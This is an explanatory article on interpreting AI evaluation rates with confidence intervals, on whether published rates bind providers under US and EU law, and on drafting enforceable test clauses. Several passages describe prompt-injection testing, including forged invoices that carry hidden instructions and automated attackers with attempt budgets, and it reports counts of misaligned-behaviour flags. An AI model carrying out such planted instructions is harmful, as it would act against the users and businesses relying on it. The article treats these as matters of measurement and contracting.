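Suppose the integrator runs two models on the same 1,000 invoices. The first misreads 30 and the second misreads 20, including 18 that both misread. The first model therefore misreads 12 invoices that the second reads correctly, and the second misreads 2 that the first reads correctly. Treating the results as separate samples gives a difference of 1 percentage point ± 1.4, which could be chance. The paired calculation gives 1 point ± 0.7, so the second model is probably better. The integrator couldn't work this out from the two published rates, even with their margins, because the paired calculation requires the number of invoices that each model alone misread.

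OpenAI's simulation on coding tasks comes close to providing them. On the same 54,218 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags for more serious misaligned behaviour and Astra received 34, a fall of 53%. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks led to flags for both models. If none did, the 95% interval for the fall would be about 30% to 69%, and any overlap would normally narrow it. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, even though both rates are close to one in a thousand. But quoting 53% without the interval would greatly overstate how precisely the size of the fall is known.

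The sample size often doesn't support small differences in a table. Anthropic bolds the best score in each column but warns that the bolding doesn't account for the margin of error. For example, Sonnet 5 leads Opus 5 by 3.4 points in refusing malicious requests in Claude Code, and each model's rate comes from ten runs of each of 61 prompts. If all 610 runs were independent, the gap would be just outside a margin of 3.3 points. If the ten runs of each prompt always gave the same result, the margin would be about 10 points. A paired comparison could narrow either margin, but it requires the results for each prompt.

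Two models can also differ even when their scores are "within the margin of error." Anthropic uses the phrase for Opus 5.5's election results, which were slightly lower than those of Opus 5. With 120 conversations per model and scores near 91%, a drop of up to about 7 points would fall within the margin, even assuming the conversations are independent. A customer who needs assurance that an upgrade is no worse should decide how large a decline it could accept, then check whether the interval rules out a larger one.

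### The best and worst of many categories

The more categories a card reports, the more likely some are to look unusually good or bad by chance. Suppose a model fails on exactly 2% of requests in each of 16 policy areas (the number of areas in Anthropic's test), and the tester runs 200 prompts in each. The worst area will typically show about eight failures, or 4%, and the best about one, or 0.5%, an eightfold difference even though the model's true failure rate is the same in every area.

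Intervals don't fully prevent this mistake. With 16 independent 95% intervals, there is a 56% chance that at least one misses the true rate. If the tester also splits each area's results by language, across seven languages, it will have 112 intervals and should expect five or six to miss. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of intervals. For 16 areas, each interval becomes about one and a half times as wide.

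An integrator that chooses to focus on fraud before seeing the results can use the ordinary interval for that category. If it instead picks the worst score from the whole table, it should use the wider interval or, better, ask for a new test of that category on fresh prompts. A real weakness will show up again, while a score that was high by chance will probably fall back towards the average. Similarly, if a provider tries five versions of a system prompt and publishes the lowest failure rate, the winning version needs a new test on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

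## Decide whether a published rate binds the provider

A buyer can read a rate correctly, with a suitable interval, and still have no claim against the provider when the product does worse. Whether the buyer has a claim depends on three legal questions, and the answers can differ for the same rate.

| Question | Who can usually act | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rate a term of the contract? | The buyer | The provider promised the rate, and the product fell short of it |
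| Is the rate a misleading statement? | A regulator, and sometimes the buyer | The statement was false or likely to mislead, or the provider lacked evidence for it |
| Must the provider declare the rate by law? | A regulator | The provider left out or misstated something the law requires |

### Is the rate a term of the contract?

In the United States, the main law on sales of goods is Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that nearly every state has adopted. Under section 2-313, a seller gives an express warranty by making "any affirmation of fact or promise" about the goods that becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". The goods must then match the statement. The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. But mere opinion or praise, which lawyers call puffery, creates no warranty.

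A specific number looks more like a warranty than "highly accurate" does, because a court can check it. According to Hospital Management, Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records, claimed an "extremely low rate" of serious errors. Pieces also advertised fewer than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000. A hospital that found five severe errors in 100,000 summaries would have evidence against the second claim, but whether five is "extremely low" would be open to dispute.

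Courts also consider whether the seller asserted a fact the buyer didn't know or only gave an opinion on something both could judge. In *Royal Business Machines v. Lorraine* (1980), a federal appeals court applied this test and treated a claim that copiers were of high quality as opinion, but a claim that they couldn't cause fires as a statement of fact. A jailbreak rate looks more like the claim about fires, since the provider ran the test and the buyer usually can't repeat it.

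Even if a court accepts a published rate as a warranty, the warranty may cover only the provider's own test. OpenAI's 99.79% is a result from its test of Astra, and it remains true even if the invoice assistant withstands only 95% of forged invoices. To win, the integrator would have to show that OpenAI had promised a rate for products built on Astra. OpenAI's warnings that several of its test results don't predict error rates in real use would make this harder.

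Article 2 also may not cover hosted software. It applies to goods, which the UCC defines as movable things. Courts have often treated software on a disk as goods, but an integrator that uses an API receives the model's answers and no copy of the model, so the transaction looks more like a service. If Article 2 doesn't apply, the state's general contract law does. A court can also enforce a specific promise under that law, but the integrator would have to show that the promise was part of the agreement.

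Standard contracts usually exclude the system card from their terms. A merger clause states that the written contract is the whole agreement, so a court generally won't let the buyer add earlier statements from a web page. A disclaimer adds that the provider supplies the service "as is" and gives no other warranties. Under section 2-316, a general disclaimer can't cancel an express warranty in the contract if the two can't reasonably be read together. So a rate in a signed schedule will usually survive the disclaimer, but a rate published only on the provider's website usually won't become a term.

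The integrator can end up bound when the provider isn't. Suppose the integrator writes "withstands 99.79% of prompt injections" in a security questionnaire, and an accounting firm attaches the answers to its contract with the integrator. The integrator has probably promised that rate for its own assistant. If an injection in a forged invoice succeeds, the firm may have a claim against the integrator, but the integrator may have none against OpenAI. Adding "in OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra" would have made the promise much narrower.

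### The Pieces Technologies case

On September 18, 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces over the hallucination rates it advertised. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time so its software could summarise patients' conditions and treatment for staff.

Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had claimed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. The two limits are equal, so a hospital would have needed definitions of "critical" and "severe" to know whether the claims described one result or two.

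Paxton's office alleged that the metrics were "likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals" about accuracy and safety, but its announcement gave no rate that it considered correct. The office relied on the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a consumer protection law. Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law to enforce against B2B clinical health* highlights that the law was used against a company whose customers were businesses, in this case hospitals. An integrator that sells only to accounting firms therefore can't assume that consumer law doesn't apply to it.

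Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) sets out the company's statement disputing the press release. Pieces said the agreement dealt only with how it reported hallucination rates under its own severity classification and did not mention the safety of its products. It also said there was no evidence of a risk to the public, and pointed out that the industry had no common classification for errors in hospital summaries.

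Pieces paid no fine, although the law allowed penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). It signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a settlement in which a company accepts duties without admitting that it broke the law. The assurance lasts five years, though Pieces says the Attorney General can end it after one year on request.

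Under the assurance, Pieces must clearly disclose what an advertised metric means and how it calculated the figure. Alternatively, it can have an independent auditor substantiate the claim, according to Singer, Hutnik and colleagues (2024) in *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces must also give customers documents that explain the product's intended purpose, its known risks and limitations, and how users can monitor it for patterns of inaccuracy. Singer and colleagues suggest that other businesses turn these terms into questions for assessing AI suppliers, and the integrator could ask a model provider almost the same questions.

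### Could Pieces have supported the number?

By the rule for tests with no failures, Pieces would have needed to grade about 300,000 notes and find no severe hallucinations to support a rate below 1 in 100,000. It had announced shortly before the settlement that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, but grading 300,000 of them would have been slow.

In a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel, a well-trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label an AI-generated summary, according to Clinical Trials Arena. At that speed, 300,000 notes would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 clinicians working full time for a year. Pieces' summaries are only about 100 words long, and looking only for severe errors would be quicker, but even at five minutes each, the work would take 25,000 hours.

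Researchers normally grade far fewer. *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (epocrates, 2026) describes a hospital study in which 100 AI-drafted summaries received detailed safety feedback, and none seemed likely to cause severe harm. By the same rule, that result supports an upper limit of about 3%, some 3,000 times the rate Pieces advertised.

Pieces could have counted the errors that doctors reported during normal use. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, its 5.4 million summaries would have contained about 54 severe hallucinations. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, they would have contained about 540. But if doctors had noticed and reported only a tenth of those, the company would still have counted 54. A claim based on user reports therefore needs an estimate of how many errors users miss or don't report.

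In an August 2023 press release, Pieces Technologies (2023) gave a hallucination rate of "<.001" in the opening summary and a severe hallucination rate of "less than 0.1%" in the text. These agree if the first is a fraction, since 0.001 is 0.1%. The rate that Texas challenged a year later was 0.001%, a hundred times lower. The software may have improved that much, or someone may have miswritten the fraction 0.001 as 0.001%.

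In the same release, Pieces said it "contractually guarantees" its low hallucination rate through a programme called SafeRead. A vendor can therefore make a rate part of the contract. But the release doesn't define a severe hallucination or explain what a hospital would receive if the actual rate were higher, and a hospital would need both to value the guarantee.

### The Workado case and later claims by Texas

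The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, took up a similar claim in 2025. Workado had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency alleged in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) that the company had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing, while its customers mostly submitted marketing text. On non-academic text, the model was right about 53% of the time.

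The problem was largely that Workado applied the 98% to text of every kind, when it came from a test on academic essays and might have been a fair result for those.

Even the 53% is ambiguous. The FTC's analysis describes it as accuracy on AI-generated text, while its April 2025 announcement refers to general-purpose content. If the testers used only AI-generated text, the 53% is a true positive rate and does not measure how often the tool mislabeled human writing as AI-generated.

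The FTC alleged that the 98% claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked evidence for it when it made the claim. A company can therefore break the law by publishing a number without evidence for it, even if the number later turns out to be right. Under a contract that promises a rate, however, whether the provider is in breach depends on whether the product meets that rate, not on how much evidence the provider had when it made the promise.

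The final order, which Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates to August 28, 2025, prohibits Workado from making claims about its detectors' effectiveness without "competent and reliable evidence". The proposed order required evidence sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness. For a model provider, quantity would presumably refer to the number of independent cases, quality to the prompts and the grader, and timeliness to the model version, but this is a guess at how the FTC would apply the terms. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standard for AI performance claims is still developing and will probably require information about a model's testing and training.

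Both companies settled, so no court ruled on whether the advertised rate was false. The cases are therefore better evidence of what regulators will pursue than of what a judge would decide. Private companies can't enforce the FTC Act, so an integrator misled by a rate would need a state-law claim, such as misrepresentation, and would normally have to show that it reasonably relied on the rate.

Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, explain that the Texas Attorney General reads the state's deception law as letting him act against any public statement that departs from a company's practice, whether or not a consumer relied on it or suffered harm. They warn that old, obscure or subjective statements could lead to a violation, and cite the state's case against the games company Roblox. If courts accept this reading, a forgotten system card could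 expose a provider to state enforcement even if no buyer had read it, and vague praise of its own product might be riskier for the provider than it is under contract law.

### What providers must declare under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare accuracy figures. These include systems that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The invoice assistant would probably not be high-risk, but a hiring assistant built on the same model probably would be.

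Article 15 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to declare its levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics. Article 13 adds that the instructions must give the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the company tested and "which can be expected", along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The instructions must therefore predict how the system will perform in use, whereas a system card can report test results and leave readers to decide what they imply.

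A hallucination rate fits easily under accuracy, and resistance to prompt injection fits under cybersecurity, but it is less clear where an over-refusal rate belongs. The two articles set no minimum score and don't expressly require a sample size, a confidence interval or the grader's error rates. A company could therefore declare 99% accuracy without giving buyers enough information to judge the figure, although a regulator might object that such instructions were not clear enough.

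The duty often falls on the integrator. In the Act, the "provider" of a high-risk system is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. If an integrator sells a hiring assistant built on GPT-6 Astra, the integrator must declare the assistant's accuracy, and OpenAI's figures for Astra alone won't be enough. Article 25 helps by requiring a written agreement in which the supplier of a component specifies the information and technical access the integrator needs to comply.

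Companies that make general-purpose models such as Astra have separate duties under Article 53. They must give integrators enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant to perform, its acceptable use policy and its licence
- its release date, architecture and number of parameters
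- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the tools and instructions needed to integrate it
- information about the data used for training, testing and validation

The list in Annex XII does not include a refusal, jailbreak or hallucination rate. An integrator could argue that it needs test results to understand a model's limitations, but Annex XII doesn't clearly require developers to provide them. The Act does require developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", to document their evaluation results, but for regulators rather than customers.

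The EU has postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026. The duties for general-purpose models already apply.

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Information for integrators about new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| European Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 |
| Information about general-purpose models on the market before August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 |
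| Accuracy declarations for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | December 2, 2027 |
| Accuracy declarations for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

A company that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). The fine doesn't compensate customers, so a buyer that wants compensation when a product misses its declared accuracy would normally still need a claim under contract law or another national law.

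### Should published rates bind providers?

Buyers have a good argument that a published rate should bind the provider. An integrator usually has to rely on the provider, which knows much more about the test and gains sales from a good result. If the provider faces no penalty for a wrong or flattering figure, it has less reason to choose a hard test or check its grader. The provider can also spread the cost of an occasional claim across many customers, which a small integrator can't do.

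The objection is that providers would publish less if each result could support a lawsuit. A cautious lawyer would prefer the vague wording of OpenAI's launch summary for Astra to the 99.79% figure. Providers would probably stop volunteering unfavourable results first, such as Claude Opus 5's low API score on suicide and self-harm conversations or the rise in GPT-6 Luna's factual errors, and integrators need those results.

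The Texas settlement lets Pieces keep advertising a rate if it explains the metric or has an auditor check it, and the FTC's proposed order required Workado to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. Under these terms, a provider that publishes a detailed system card faces less legal risk than one that advertises a bare percentage. The broad reading of Texas law that Bracewell and Syed describe discourages detail, because every extra page gives the state more statements to compare with the company's practice. Neither settlement concerned a system card, so we don't yet know which effect would be stronger.

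The objection is much stronger against a promise about a customer's product than against a promise about the test. OpenAI can't control the integrator's system prompt, its payment tools or the forgers who target the integrator's customers, so it would reasonably want a higher price, or a say in those conditions, before guaranteeing the assistant's failure rate. But it knows how many attacks it ran, on which version of Astra and with which grader. Being held to an accurate account of its test would be a small burden for an honest provider, and would give the integrator a figure it could safely repeat.

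## Write a rate that can be tested and enforced

An accurate account of a past test gives the integrator a figure it can cite, but no remedy if the model does worse next year. To provide a remedy, the provider has to promise the result of a future test. The contract must describe that test so exactly that two companies in a dispute would run it the same way and reach the same verdict. "The assistant will misread no more than 1% of invoices" is too vague because it doesn't specify which invoices to test, how many, or who decides what counts as misread.

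### Which rates a provider can promise

A provider can most safely promise a rate on a fixed, versioned test, because it can run the test before signing. The contract should still state whether the promise covers only the listed prompts or also others like them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates the two in its AI 800-3 report. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST's February 2026 summary, calls performance on the listed questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Estimates of generalized accuracy need a wider confidence interval, because chance affects which questions end up in the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the listed questions but not on the wider universe.

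If the test uses the same 500 invoices every quarter, the provider takes little risk, but the integrator learns little about other invoices. With 500 new invoices each time, the integrator learns more, but the provider may get an unlucky draw. Chance affects the result even with a fixed list, because a model may answer the same prompt differently on each run. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of questions but answered each question more consistently in one set than in the other. The contract should therefore fix the number of runs per prompt.

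The accounting firms care most about the error rate on their own invoices. The provider can promise that rate too, but only if somebody monitors it, for example by checking a random sample of invoices every week. The provider would also want protection against changes it can't control. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) distinguish two of these. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when the integrator signs up sole traders who photograph crumpled receipts. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes, as when a government raises a tax rate. A contract could limit the promise to agreed types of invoice and give the provider a month to adapt to a new tax rule.

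The parties will probably have to write their own monitoring plan. After three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) reported repeated calls for more guidance on methods for monitoring AI systems after deployment.

A provider can promise a rate against a named attack process with a fixed budget, such as a particular version of an automated attacker that gets 15 attempts per scenario. Because attackers learn, no provider can sensibly promise a rate against every future attacker, but the integrator can ask for commitments about the provider's conduct, such as adding new attacks to the test every quarter and fixing serious weaknesses within 30 days.

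### What the clause must contain

A contract needs to state every part of the claim behind a rate, from the number of cases to the definition of the behaviour. It also needs a pass mark and, for attacks, a limit on the number of attempts.

The table uses the invoice assistant as its example.

| Component | Does the promise fail without it? | Dispute if it is missing | Wording that would settle it |
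|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and denominator | Yes | The integrator counts invoices with any error, and the provider counts wrong fields | "A failure is an invoice with at least one wrong field. The rate is failures divided by all invoices submitted, including any the safeguards block." |
| Attempt budget | Yes, for attacks | A forger succeeds on the twelfth try, and the provider says it promised resistance to one | "The attacker has 15 attempts per scenario. One success makes the scenario a failure." |
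| System configuration | Yes | The provider tested with safeguards that the integrator's account lacks | "The test uses the model version, system prompt, tools, reasoning effort and safeguards in Schedule A." |
| Prompt source and population | Yes | The provider says the failed invoices were unusually hard | "The test administrator draws invoices at random from the sealed pool that Schedule B describes." |
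| Grader and its error rates | Yes without a grader; the parties can measure its error rates during the test | The provider calls half the recorded failures false alarms | "The grader in Schedule C marks every response. The adjudicator reviews every failure it records and 200 random passes." |
| Sample size and pass mark | Yes | The assistant misreads one invoice in 50, and the parties disagree about whether 2% is a breach or bad luck | "The test has 1,570 invoices. The assistant passes if it fails on no more than 22." |
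| Interval | No, if the clause gives the sample size, pass mark and sampling method | The parties use different formulas | None, or "Exact 95% interval, with each supplier as one cluster." |

The behaviour row should include any scoring formula. On HealthBench, GPT-5.5 scores 58.4 and GPT-6 Astra scores 56.9 before any adjustment. After OpenAI adjusts for answer length, Astra scores 58.3 and GPT-5.5 scores 56.5. If Astra's provider had promised "a higher HealthBench score than GPT-5.5", it could cite the adjusted scores as proof that it kept the promise, while the customer could cite the unadjusted scores as proof that it didn't.

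The clause should also name the version of the test. OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests within three weeks of releasing Astra and added the model's results on the new versions to an appendix. A clause that named only "OpenAI's alignment tests" would leave it unclear which results counted.

The parties have to state how they drew the sample, what counts as a failure and which configuration they tested, because they can't calculate these from the results. They don't have to state the rate or its confidence interval if the results are enough to calculate them. If the assistant misreads 22 of 1,570 independently drawn invoices, anyone can calculate a rate of 1.4% and an exact 95% interval of about 0.9% to 2.1%. But if the 1,570 invoices came from 157 suppliers, with ten near-copies from each, that interval would probably be too narrow, and no one could tell from the totals alone.

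### Astra's 99.79% as a contract clause

The table turns OpenAI's headline figure for prompt injection into a contract clause. OpenAI hasn't offered these terms. The right-hand column shows how much of each part of the clause comes from OpenAI's system cards for Astra and GPT-5.6.

| Clause | What OpenAI's cards supply |
|---|---|
| "The provider will test GPT-6 Astra, version V," | The model's name, but not the exact version tested |
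| "with the tools, system prompt and reasoning effort in Schedule A and production safeguards on," | Missing for this test |
| "against hidden instructions from GPT-Red, version W, which controls one message per scenario," | The attacker and its access, but not the attacker's version |
| "in 2,500 scenarios that the test administrator draws at random from the sealed pool, with one attack in each." | The general kind of attack, but no number of scenarios or queries |
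| "An attack succeeds if the action log shows that Astra carried out the planted instruction." | The general idea of a successful attack, but no grader |
| "The rate is successful attacks divided by all attacks." | A similar definition that divides by all queries to the model |
| "The provider promises a rate of 0.21% or less." | Supplied, as the complement of 99.79% |
| "Astra passes if no more than nine attacks succeed." | Missing |
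| "If Astra fails, Schedule D sets out the remedies." | Not something we would expect in a system card |

With these numbers, a model with a true rate of 0.21% would fail about 4% of the time, and a model with three times that rate, 0.63%, would pass about 5% of the time.

OpenAI would have good reason to run this new test before it signed. Its published rate is an average over queries, and if GPT-Red attacked some scenarios many times, a test with one attack in each of 2,500 scenarios might give a different result. The integrator has reason to ask for a different attacker, because OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker through the same GPT-Red approach that it uses for the test. The 99.79% may therefore partly reflect training against a similar attacker.

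The other prompt injection figure in Astra's card, Gray Swan's 8.5%, would be easier to turn into a contract clause. OpenAI states the number of attacks, the attempt budget, when Gray Swan collected the attacks and that safeguards were on. The clause would still need to specify a grader and, because the 8.5% is an average across behaviours, the number of behaviours Gray Swan tested.

### How to set the pass mark

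Suppose the provider promises that the assistant will misread no more than 1% of invoices, and the parties agree to test it on 500. The obvious pass mark is five, since five is 1% of 500. The probability that the assistant passes is

P(pass) = the sum, for i from 0 to c, of C(N, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ.

Here N is the number of invoices, c is the pass mark, p is the true failure rate, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i invoices from N. If p is exactly 1%, the assistant passes 62% of the time and fails 38% of the time, even though the provider has kept its promise. If p is 2%, twice the promised rate, the assistant passes 6.5% of the time.

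This test protects the integrator reasonably well but is hard on the provider, which would need a true failure rate of about 0.5% to be 95% sure of passing. A provider that understood this would charge for the risk or promise a higher failure rate.

Changing only the pass mark moves the risk from one party to the other. If the pass mark stays at 1%, testing more invoices helps only the integrator, as the third row shows.

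| Invoices | Pass mark | Provider at exactly 1% fails | Provider at 2% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 38% | 6.5% |
| 500 | 8 | 7% | 33% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 44% | Under 0.1% |
| 1,570 | 22 | About 5% | About 5% |

If the pass mark equals the promised rate, a provider exactly at that rate will fail nearly half of all large tests, because chance puts the result above the mark almost as often as below it. The solution is to agree on both a promised rate, at which the provider should nearly always pass, and a rejectable rate, at which it should nearly always fail. The pass mark lies between the two. If the provider's true rate also lies between them, neither party can count on a particular result.

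The closer the two rates are, the more invoices the test needs. These designs keep each party's risk at about 5% for a promised rate of 1%:

| Rejectable rate | Invoices | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 530 | 9 |
| 2% | 1,570 | 22 |
| 1.5% | 5,325 | 65 |

The integrator should therefore work out which failure rate would really hurt its business. If its staff could cope with 2% but not 3%, it can save money by choosing the 530-invoice test.

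An integrator might instead want the provider to prove that the true rate is below 1%. A test of 500 invoices at 95% confidence would then allow only one failure. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5%, half the promised limit, would fail that test about 71% of the time. The demand may be reasonable where a single failure could be disastrous, but for invoices it would mostly penalize good providers.

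These calculations assume that cases are independent. If the 500 invoices consist of ten near-copies from each of 50 suppliers, and the assistant misreads either all ten or none, one difficult supplier is enough to fail the test. A provider with a 1% error rate would still fail about 40% of the time, but one with a 2% rate would pass 36% of the time instead of 6.5%. The parties should draw invoices from as many suppliers as they can.

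### Let a person settle disputed cases

An automatic grader's errors can make a carefully chosen pass mark unreliable. Suppose the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of correct answers. In the 1,570-invoice test, a provider with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would receive about 30 flags on average, only 14 of them for real failures. With a pass mark of 22, that provider would fail the test about 91% of the time.

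A human adjudicator could remove most of these false alarms by reading roughly 30 responses. In the contract, this person's verdict replaces the perfect "oracle" in Chouldechova and colleagues' definition. The parties should choose the adjudicator before the test and supply written marking instructions. The adjudicator should decide each case without knowing how close the provider is to the pass mark.

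The grader will also have missed some failures, so the adjudicator should read a random sample of the responses the grader passed. The contract should set the minimum sample size required before an estimate of the missed failures can be added to the total.

For actions such as payments, the parties often don't need a language model as grader, because the test ledger will show whether the assistant paid the forger. The adjudicator will rarely have anything to decide.

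### Keep the prompts secret and replace them

Neither party should hold the prompts. The provider could train on them, and the integrator could fill the test with invoices it knows the assistant misreads. A neutral administrator can hold the pool and draw the sample, and both parties can receive practice prompts of the same kind.

NIST has started a similar programme, AI Technology Evaluation, which tests volunteers' models on data their developers haven't seen, in an environment that NIST controls (NIST, 2026). MLCommons, an industry consortium, similarly separates the practice prompts for its AILuminate safety benchmark from the hidden prompts it uses for official grades. An integrator could point to either programme if a provider objects to secret prompts.

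Test prompts are hard to keep secret once testing starts, because any that the administrator sends through the provider's ordinary API pass through the provider's servers. The contract should forbid the provider from storing the prompts or training on them. Even with that ban, the administrator should retire prompts after one or two tests.

New prompts may be harder than the old ones, which would be unfair to the provider. The administrator can check by running the original model version on both sets, if the provider keeps that version available.

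### Test again when something changes

The contract should require the provider to give notice of a new version and to keep the old one running until the new one passes.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sets a standard for AI agents and arranges insurance based on it. Its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, recommends reassessment after other material changes, including changes to system prompts, tools, permissions, data sources or safeguards. AIUC generally prefers a targeted reassessment if the company making the change can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. For example, an integrator that only connects a new accounting program may need to repeat the payment tests but not the test of how well the assistant reads invoices.

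The integrator makes many of these changes. If it rewrites the system prompt, it would be fair to suspend the provider's promise until the assistant passes the test again. It would also be fair for whichever party made the change to pay for the new test.

Repeated testing gives a good provider more chances to fail by bad luck. If it has a 5% chance of failing each quarterly test, it has about a 19% chance of failing at least one in a year. The contract can reduce this risk by allowing one retest on fresh prompts after a failure. In the 1,570-invoice design, a provider with a true rate of 1% would fail both tests only about 0.25% of the time, while a provider with a true rate of 2% would fail both about 90% of the time. The contract shouldn't allow unlimited retests, because a bad provider could keep retesting until it passed by luck.

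### Choose a remedy before the test

If the contract only requires the provider to meet the rate, the integrator may have to prove in court how much money it lost because the rate was 2% instead of 1%. Agreeing on a remedy in advance avoids much of this dispute. After a first failed retest, the provider might have 30 days to correct the problem, with a lower price in the meantime. If the problem remains after that, the integrator could return to the previous version or end the contract without a penalty.

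The integrator can base the price reduction on what extra failures cost it. If it processes 10,000 invoices a month and each misread one takes $20 of staff time to correct, each percentage point added to the error rate costs $2,000 a month. US courts may refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is far out of proportion to the likely loss, so the parties should keep a record of this calculation.

A promised failure rate doesn't make each failure a breach of contract. If a vendor promises that its assistant will misread at most 1% of invoices, the assistant can misread 100 of 10,000 without a breach, even if one of those errors sends $50,000 to the wrong account. A customer that wants compensation for that loss needs a separate promise or insurance.

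### What the reporting standards require

A contract can borrow some of its wording from official guidance. NIST published a draft of AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes practices for choosing a test, running it and reporting the results. NIST expects good evaluation practices to help inform purchasing decisions. Under the draft, testers should report confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. The draft's guidelines are voluntary, so they bind a provider only if the contract requires it to follow them.

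*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's draft. The network's members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. The paper advises testers to compare automatic grades with human judgements on a representative sample, and to record every change they make to the prompts or scoring during development. An integrator could write both into a contract as requirements.

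However, the network's guidance excludes refusal testing and other adversarial tests, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. It therefore suits a test of how accurately the assistant answers tax questions much better than a test of over-refusal or prompt injection. A contract that only required "testing in line with international best practice" would leave the most difficult choices undecided.

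In July 2026, NIST released draft templates for public documentation of AI and opened them for comment until September 16. If providers adopted a common template, an integrator could more easily see which parts of a clause a system card already supplied.

### What insurers and certifiers test

Some insurers already pay out when an AI system misses an agreed rate. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* describes a policy from Mosaic Insurance and the reinsurer Munich Re that covers up to €15 million. The AI company first guarantees a level of performance to its customer, and the insurer writes that level into the policy. Dennis Bertram, who heads AI underwriting at Mosaic, told the newspaper that the threshold differs for every risk.

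Bertram's examples are a property valuation within 10% of the final sale price, a quality-control system that detects 95% of defects and a fraud detector that identifies at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. Before offering cover, the insurer compares the model's past predictions with actual outcomes to decide whether the promised level is realistic. According to Reinsurance News, the insurer also settles claims on measurable performance data, without a lengthy investigation.

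These examples depend on the right answer eventually becoming known. A house sells for a known price, so the insurer doesn't need a grader to determine it. Fraud detection is harder to measure, because a company can calculate the share of fraud it detected only if it later learns about the fraud it missed. A refusal or a hallucination in a chat may never produce a recorded outcome. The integrator could probably define an insurable rate for wrong payments more easily than one for wrong tax advice.

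Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a marketing page, states that the company has insured AI performance since 2018 and also covers liability for hallucinations. In one example, an AI company guarantees that its model will catch every fraudulent transaction, and Munich Re pays for any it misses. This guarantee promises compensation but is not evidence that the model catches all fraud. Munich Re also suggests that insured customers can skip long trials, but an accounting firm would still need a trial to find out how many invoices its staff must recheck.

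Armilla, a start-up insurer, offers something similar. GARP (2025), an association of risk managers, describes Armilla Guaranteed as a contractual performance guarantee for AI vendors, backed by a group of reinsurers. The customer should check which test triggers a payment and whether the policy has the same components as any other clause.

AIUC combines certification with insurance. According to Fortune (2025), independent auditors try to make an AI agent fail, hallucinate or leak data, and the price of insurance depends on how safe the agent proves to be. One control in AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, requires outside experts to test for hallucinations at least every three months, according to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*. The control calls for a defined scope and method but doesn't set a common test for all companies. Two certified assistants could therefore have taken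 quite different tests, so a buyer should ask for the results as well as the certificate.

AIUC argues that testing only the underlying model can't show whether a company has properly controlled the product built on it. AIUC benefits commercially from this argument because it leads to more audits, but the large differences between configurations in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own results support it. In AIUC's hypothetical example, which is similar to the invoice assistant, an assessor tries to make an agent issue an unauthorised refund, and the report records the acceptance criteria, findings and any retest.

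### The cost of testing and the risk of tuning

A provider could object that this is too much work for an ordinary software contract. If a person needs three minutes to check an invoice, the 1,570-invoice test takes about 80 hours, and four tests a year take more than 300. A small integrator may pay less for the model itself than for that labor. An answer key for the test invoices would greatly reduce the work, because a program could compare the fields and the adjudicator would need to read only disputed cases. Several integrators with similar products could also share one administrator and one pool of prompts, although each would still have to test its own configuration.

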